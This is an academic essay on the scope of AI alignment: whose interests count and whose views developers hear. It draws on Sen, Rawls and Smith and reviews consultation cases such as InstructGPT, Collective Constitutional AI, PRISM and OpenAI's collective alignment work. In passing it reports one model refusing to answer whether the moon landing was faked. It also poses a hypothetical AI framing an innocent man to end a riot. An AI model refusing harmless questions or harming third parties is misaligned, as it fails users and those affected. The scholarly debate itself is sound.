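Exclusionary neglect depends on how narrowly an AI's makers define whom it should serve. A system aligned with its operator can neglect its users, and one aligned with a country's citizens can neglect foreigners. Even "all of humanity" leaves out animals, and also future people if it means everyone now alive. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that a system works well when it serves users and society in keeping with the aspirations of "that society". But a fishing fleet could plan its catches with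 an AI that follows its country's ideals perfectly and still empty the waters that villages in another country depend on. Citizens of the fleet's country might care about the villagers and build that concern into the system, but the villagers would then depend on those citizens' goodwill.

The Rawlsian defence that Valentini sets out is weaker for AI than for most domestic laws, because a company whose system screens job applicants in fifty countries shapes the living conditions of many people abroad.

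Inclusionary incoherence arises in population policy, but companies also face an everyday version when they align a system with its users. Suppose a chatbot could be blunt or flattering. The blunt version would have 5 million users, and the flattering one would have those 5 million plus another million who enjoy flattery. Among the 5 million, 2.7 million prefer bluntness and 2.3 million prefer flattery, so bluntness wins a vote. With the extra million included, flattery wins by 3.3 million to 2.7 million. Each group would choose the version that produces that group, so the company cannot decide which to build by doing what its users want. It can at least ask the extra million, who exist either way, but it could not ask people whose existence depends on the choice, such as the children of couples whom a dating system might introduce.

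AI also raises a related problem that Sen did not discuss: a group's members can stay the same while their values change. Gabriel notes that recommendation systems can shape people's preferences even as they learn to "give us what we want". A system that later consulted its users would get answers partly shaped by its own past influence. Developers therefore seem to need some judgement from people the system has not influenced, and Sen could have used this as a reason for consulting outsiders.

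Procedural parochialism is probably the most serious of the three for AI, because nobody has to intend it. If the developers, the people who rate a model's answers and the customers all share a prejudice, they will all find the system's behaviour reasonable. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) similarly complains that alignment research centres on Western philosophy and treats its morality as absolute. It calls for openness to "excluded knowledges" and suggests starting from Hinduism, which it regards as unusually accommodating of different views. Sen's objection would apply to that proposal too if its followers consulted only one another. The whole world may also share a prejudice at a given time, and then consulting people in other countries would not help much. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be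 doing the same.

### Being counted and being heard

Exclusionary neglect is mainly about whose interests count, and procedural parochialism is about whose views the makers hear. These can be different people. For example, a person born in 2150 has interests but cannot tell anyone what she thinks, while a retired judge in a distant country may have a useful opinion about a system that will never affect him.

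The training methods do not settle either matter. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers or, in constitutional AI, on a written list of principles. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that constitutional AI works the same way whether the principles come from moral theory or from asking all the people affected. The paper also mentions procedures in which experts add reasons that others have missed, or veto reasons they reject. Sen's outsiders could add reasons, but he gives them no veto.

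Democratic theorists have mostly asked who should share in the decision itself. They have proposed several tests, which differ from Sen's in whom they include and in what they entitle those people to.

| Principle | Who qualifies | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| All-affected | Anyone whose interests the decision affects | A share in the decision |
| All-subjected | Anyone who must live under the resulting rules | A share in the decision |
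| Affinity | Anyone with the group's common identity or ties | A share in the decision |
| Sen's enlightenment relevance | Anyone whose view may improve the judgement | A hearing |

A German company might use an AI system to screen job applicants. The all-subjected principle would include the applicants, wherever they live, because they must accept its decisions. The all-affected principle would add their families, and perhaps workers at rival firms. Affinity would favour Germans, including those who will never apply. Sen would also want to hear from a labour researcher in Brazil who has seen a similar system go wrong.

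At first sight, the all-affected principle fits AI best, and Weidinger and Gabriel seem to have it in mind. But it has its own version of inclusionary incoherence, because who is affected can depend on what the group decides. The company's decision affects far more people if it adopts the system than if it rejects it. Including everyone whom any of the options might affect would avoid this, but for a widely used AI that could be nearly everybody. Sen avoids the problem by giving outsiders no share in the decision. An applicant might fairly answer that a hearing is of little use to her if the company can then ignore what she said. Sen's proposal works better as an addition to the all-affected principle than as a substitute, since it brings in the Brazilian researcher, whom the principle leaves out.

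### Do "the values of humanity" exist?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that trying to align AI with all of humanity leaves it without a usable target. If "human values" means the preferences everyone shares, he says, the set is "effectively empty" because people value conflicting things. Values that everyone accepts, such as justice or welfare, are too vague to tell a system what to do. He concludes that a system is only ever aligned for somebody and to some degree. He expects the worst failures where the people a system affects are not the people who build it, use it or profit from it.

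A partial ordering answers part of this, because it needs agreement only on particular comparisons, which can be specific enough to use. Doctors and priests who disagree about assisted dying could still agree that a medical chatbot should not make up a drug dose.

LaCroix is right, however, about raw preferences. Among eight billion people, somebody will dissent from almost any comparison, so requiring strict unanimity would leave the ordering empty. Korinek and Balwit therefore accept near-universal agreement, while Sen would drop views that don't survive questioning. Both methods avoid an empty ordering, but somebody has to set the threshold or judge which views survive. LaCroix has a similar doubt about fair procedures in general, because power and expertise give some participants more influence than others.

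An AI also has to act when the ordering does not rank the options. A chatbot asked a question that philosophers can leave open must still answer it, decline, or describe the disagreement, and people may disagree about which is right. Korinek and Balwit suggest that in some of these cases society may agree to leave the choice to the operator. That is reasonable for product design, but less reassuring when the open question is whether to harm someone.

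### When the group wants to harm someone

A system that reliably does what a group wants could be very dangerous to someone the group wants to harm, and making the group larger does not obviously help that person. Gabriel observes that it could be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person to prevent violence, even when doing so is in a society's collective interest.

Suppose an AI could end a riot by framing an innocent man, and everyone in the city except him wants it to. If the shared ordering requires strict unanimity, his dissent leaves framing him and sparing him unranked. Korinek and Balwit define a system as misaligned only if it contradicts the shared ordering, so the AI could do either without being misaligned. If near-universal agreement is enough, framing him ranks higher despite his dissent, and an AI that spared him would be misaligned.

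Including outsiders would help the man somewhat. People far from the riot are not afraid of it, and Smith thought such distance made a spectator impartial. If many of them sided with the man, agreement would no longer be near-universal and the comparison would be open again. But an open comparison still permits the system to frame him. And if the outsiders only advise, the city can listen to them and frame him anyway.

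A rule that the system may not do this to anyone, whatever the group prefers, would protect him. Korinek and Balwit regard rights as a common way to express a society's partial agreement, and Gabriel describes them as limits on what may be done to a person for the general good. Such a rule can follow from Sen's view if the case for framing the man fails under scrutiny, because everyone whose view remains then ranks sparing him higher. That result comes from a standard of moral equality, which Valentini thinks Sen must assume, and not from consulting more people.

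### An AI as the impartial spectator

Some writers have wondered whether an AI could do the consulting for us. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, suggests a tool to supplement a person's own conscience. It could draw on far more social and moral circumstances than anyone meets in a lifetime, and so correct for the person's narrow upbringing. He cites *The Idea of Justice* in support of learning from people far outside our own culture, including disinterested ones. Smith's spectator cannot look beyond his society without examining what lies outside it, and Tomczak hopes that a machine could do some of the examining. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, likewise suggest that impartial deliberation could guide an AI's own moral reasoning as well as our choice of principles for it.

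Tomczak warns that a system informed only by our own society would repeat our prejudices and could strengthen them. He adds that a person would need to be able to question its advice, and even then she might not be able to tell whether its judgement or her own was better justified. He leaves responsibility with the human being, whose conscience the tool is meant to assist.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* objects to relying on AI for moral judgement at all. For Smith, people develop a conscience by trying to see themselves as others do. Someone who asks a chatbot what to do skips that effort, which the essay compares to sending somebody else to the gym for you. In time, they may be able to receive moral judgements but not make them. This objection is strong against obeying an AI, but weaker against asking one for arguments and assessing them yourself, as Sen wants a group to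 do with advice from abroad.

A chatbot also differs from the foreigners it would replace. It can report what people elsewhere have written, which may be more than a committee would find on its own. But if the committee asks it what a Kenyan farmer would think of a proposal, the answer is still an imagined farmer's opinion, whereas a real farmer could say that the committee was asking the wrong question. Golemboski's criticism of imagined spectators applies to the chatbot's answer too.

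The company that made the chatbot will often have a stake in the answer, particularly when the question is how to regulate AI. Its developers have also aligned the system with somebody's values. If they consulted only themselves when choosing those values, a committee that used the system to escape its own prejudices would be getting the developers' prejudices.

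## Who has been consulted, and whose values are required, 2022 to 2026

Developers consult people besides themselves when they choose a model's values. In 2022 OpenAI relied on about 40 contractors, and later consultations reached a thousand people or more. None of the companies set out to follow Sen. To compare these cases with what he wanted, we need to know who chose the values, whom they represented, which affected people were missing, and whether anybody had to consider a view from outside.

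### OpenAI's contractors

In 2022 OpenAI trained a language model called InstructGPT to follow instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and OpenAI then trained the model to give answers the contractors would prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) write that this method can align a model to a "specific human reference group", which they describe. They do not claim that it aligned InstructGPT with human values in general.

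Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so it would usually have missed a disagreement. The company's researchers also influenced the result, because they wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because their requests became the training material. OpenAI had admitted most of those customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

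OpenAI also chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. This is sensible quality control when answers are either right or wrong, but on questions of value it screens out the people most likely to notice a prejudice the researchers share, which worsens procedural parochialism.

Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that they, the contractors or the customers were the right people to ask. They say that the wider population, which the model may affect indirectly, also has a stake, but nobody represented that population.

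### A constitution drafted by Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked members of the public to draft a constitution for training a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a pilot without that filter produced poor data. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot on the online platform Polis and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive proposals, 275 statements remained.

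The researchers selected statements by their support in each of two groups of voters, rather than by overall popularity. Software sorted the voters into groups with different voting patterns, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90 per cent of a large group and 50 per cent of a small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, well below the cut-off of about 0.72. It would be rejected even if the large group contained four-fifths of the voters, which would mean that 82 per cent of all voters agreed with it.

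This protects minorities better than a majority vote does, and it is a looser version of the unanimity on which Sen bases his partial ordering. But it protects a minority only if its members vote distinctively enough to form one of the groups. Ten members of a small religious community would be counted within a larger group. People outside the United States had no vote, so this was closed impartiality among the residents of one country, as in the British experiments with the veil of ignorance.

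Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. On a standard test of social bias, the model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, and it did equally well in mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

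These results give Sen some support if we treat Anthropic's staff as the focal group. In that case, the American public were outsiders whose views improved the model on a measure that AI developers already used. If the focal group is the American public, we cannot learn from the experiment what foreigners might have added.

Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles, respect for disability rights, in its later models.

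### Wider samples

Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, surveyed 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Among other questions, they asked participants to describe in their own words how an AI should always behave. They were collecting data for other researchers to use, so nobody had to change a model in response.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the answers and found that 49 per cent of people asked for truthfulness and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some to hear unpopular views. This supports LaCroix's complaint that shared values are too vague.

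However, the percentages are weaker evidence of disagreement than they seem. The average answer was only 40 words long, and a person who did not mention truthfulness probably still does not want a chatbot to lie to her. The coding was also rather subjective. Two people who classified the same answers had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The better evidence of conflict is that some participants asked for things that others explicitly rejected, including safety restrictions and human-like behaviour.

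Other researchers have since built larger datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied the preferences of 15,000 people, using representative samples from five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used a values survey of 92 countries to generate artificial examples of what people with those values would prefer. Their dataset covers many more countries, but the survey respondents did not say what they wanted from a chatbot. Golemboski's worry about imagined spectators applies here, because the examples depend on how well a system can guess people's preferences from their survey answers.

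### OpenAI asks about its rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each saw 5 to 20 requests on contentious topics, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons.

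The participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had another model rank the same answers according to its interpretation of the Spec, and the participants agreed with that model about 80 per cent of the time. This supports the Spec less than it may seem to, because OpenAI chose the requests and acknowledges that its ranking model had previously been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

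Where people disagreed with the Spec, researchers or a model turned their objections into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that models may produce political content for a broad audience. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people, although many participants wanted it, because it feared large-scale manipulation. It also postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults.

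Sen would not object to the refusal as such, provided OpenAI had considered the objections properly. OpenAI also had a serious reason to refuse, since participants had judged single answers and had not been asked to think about a political campaign sending out millions of them. But OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in its own rules, decided for itself whether it had considered the objections properly. It did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. OpenAI also doubts whether a process with so many automated steps offers enough legitimacy.

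A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how a minority's view can disappear even after it has been recorded. It presents the criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. The shorter version keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a criterion that the answer should explain the Islamic context in which people there accept the practice. The short list left that out and kept one about the effects on gender equality.

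They then tested both versions on new answers, with 297 new participants from 31 countries and many of the original ones. Both versions correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60 per cent of the time. Dropping the conflicting criteria hardly affected the predictions, but average agreement would change little even if a small group lost its say.

| Case | Who decided | Who took part | Who was missing | Effect on a released model |
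|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI's researchers | About 40 contractors, and customers through their requests | Most people the model affected | Shaped the model's behaviour |
| Public constitution, 2023 | American voters for the experiment, Anthropic for its products | 1,002 American adults | People abroad, and Americans unfamiliar with generative AI | One principle |
| PRISM, 2024 | Nobody, as it was a research dataset | 1,500 online workers in 75 countries | People who do not speak English | None directly |
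| OpenAI's consultation, 2025 | OpenAI's internal reviewers | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | People who cannot read English | Clearer rules on political content |

Nobody in these cases had a duty to consider a view from outside. The companies invited people to speak, chose the questions and could have decided not to ask any. Peter and Devlin call such exercises consultative, because participants give opinions but have no power over the finished model. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* concludes that neither expert judgement nor public participation is likely to secure legitimacy by itself, and recommends combining them with safeguards against a monopoly over AI.

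That criticism is fair if the purpose of consulting people is to give them authority over the model. Sen's purpose was to improve a judgement, which consultation can do without a binding vote. It still requires some assurance that the company will listen to inconvenient answers, and so far there is none.

### What the developers' rules say about third parties

A person who had no part in writing a model's rules may still have some protection under them. Anthropic's current approach relies on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values it wants its Claude models to have. The document distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should take into account. The first group, called "principals", consists of Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and Claude's users. A third party is not a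 principal, so Claude need not obey her, but it should still care about her wellbeing.

If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for example, it should be honest and considerate to the seller "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". Claude therefore must not deceive the seller, but it need not get them a good price. We would expect the same of a decent human agent. The constitution also tells Claude to avoid harm to society more broadly, which gives some weight to people outside the conversation.

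OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* bases the rules on five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes them, minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Care also means following relevant social norms, which could help a model avoid offending people, but a norm can itself be a prejudice, as the acceptance of infanticide was in Athens.

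Both companies thus direct their models to count outsiders' interests, which reduces exclusionary neglect, but the companies still write the rules and decide how much those interests weigh. Outsiders also need to understand the rules before they can object to them. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that Anthropic addressed its constitution primarily to Claude and seems to underplay its effects on individuals and on humanity. Anthropic did consult external reviewers. Several Claude models also contributed to the text, but they are hardly outsiders because they were trained on Anthropic's values.

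### Values required by governments

Some governments specify a model's values themselves. Since August 2023, China's interim measures have required generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland to uphold core socialist values. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology he wanted kept out.

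In both cases the country is the focal group, and its government speaks for it. A member of a minority has only as much influence over the required values as the political system allows her, and developers can comply without asking anyone abroad. Requiring neutrality doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to decide which opinions are ideological. A position on gun ownership or public health care that seems neutral in the United States may seem partisan in Europe. If a company sells the same model to the US government and to customers abroad, those customers may get the American idea of neutrality too.

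### The case for local alignment

A community has good reasons to want a model that reflects its own values. Peter and Devlin argue that training on human ratings narrows a model's range of answers towards the raters' preferences. When a company then offers the model worldwide as a general-purpose system, it presents a small group's values as everyone's. Other people may find that the model's answers insult them, stereotype them or leave their view out of an account of their own history.

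Peter and Devlin think that adding more people to the training data does not solve this if the same company still decides what to do with their answers. They want communities to shape models for particular uses, with room for disagreement inside each community. Models whose parameters are public make this easier, because others can adapt them. Peter and Devlin argue that a chatbot that helps people decide how to vote needs a different form of alignment from an AI character in a video game.

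Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale draw on Kush Varshney's *Decolonial AI Alignment*. In their summary, Varshney objects to a single model for everyone as a form of moral universalism, in which developers impose their own values on a global audience. A global average could also override a minority's values, since a community of fifty thousand would have almost no effect on an average of a billion people's preferences.

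But a community can be as closed as a company. If a country's citizens adapt a voting-advice chatbot to their own values, it may well serve them better than one designed in California. But foreign residents who cannot vote, and farmers abroad whose living depends on the tariffs it discusses, may have had no say in it. If the citizens share a prejudice against a minority, the chatbot will probably share it too, and its answers can now be defended as having the community's approval. Peter and Devlin insist on debate within a community, which would help dissenting members but not people outside it. Ouyang and colleagues had already suggested separate models for groups with different values, and noted that such models might still affect the rest of society.

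Sen leaves the judgement with the focal group, so his proposal does not require a single global target. A community could control its own model and still consider objections from elsewhere. Varshney's argument is compatible with this, but his reason for listening is narrower. He wants to bring in knowledge that dominant groups have shut out, while Sen would also hear a critic from a powerful country if she had noticed something the community had missed. A community that has suffered from outsiders' confident opinions may reasonably distrust that critic, and Sen gives it no reason to obey her.

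### The UN Global Dialogue

No developer or community is likely to organize worldwide consultation by itself. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other interested parties can discuss AI. The first took place in July 2026. The Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 experts to inform the discussion, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or an affiliation. That rule prevents the countries with the largest AI companies from filling the panel, although experts from 40 countries could still have similar educations and assumptions.

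A dialogue among governments has the weakness that Sen found in Rawls's meeting of peoples, since a person whose government ignores her has nobody to speak for her. Admitting companies, researchers and campaigning organizations helps somewhat, at least for people who have an organization to represent them. But the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot make a developer answer an objection raised there.
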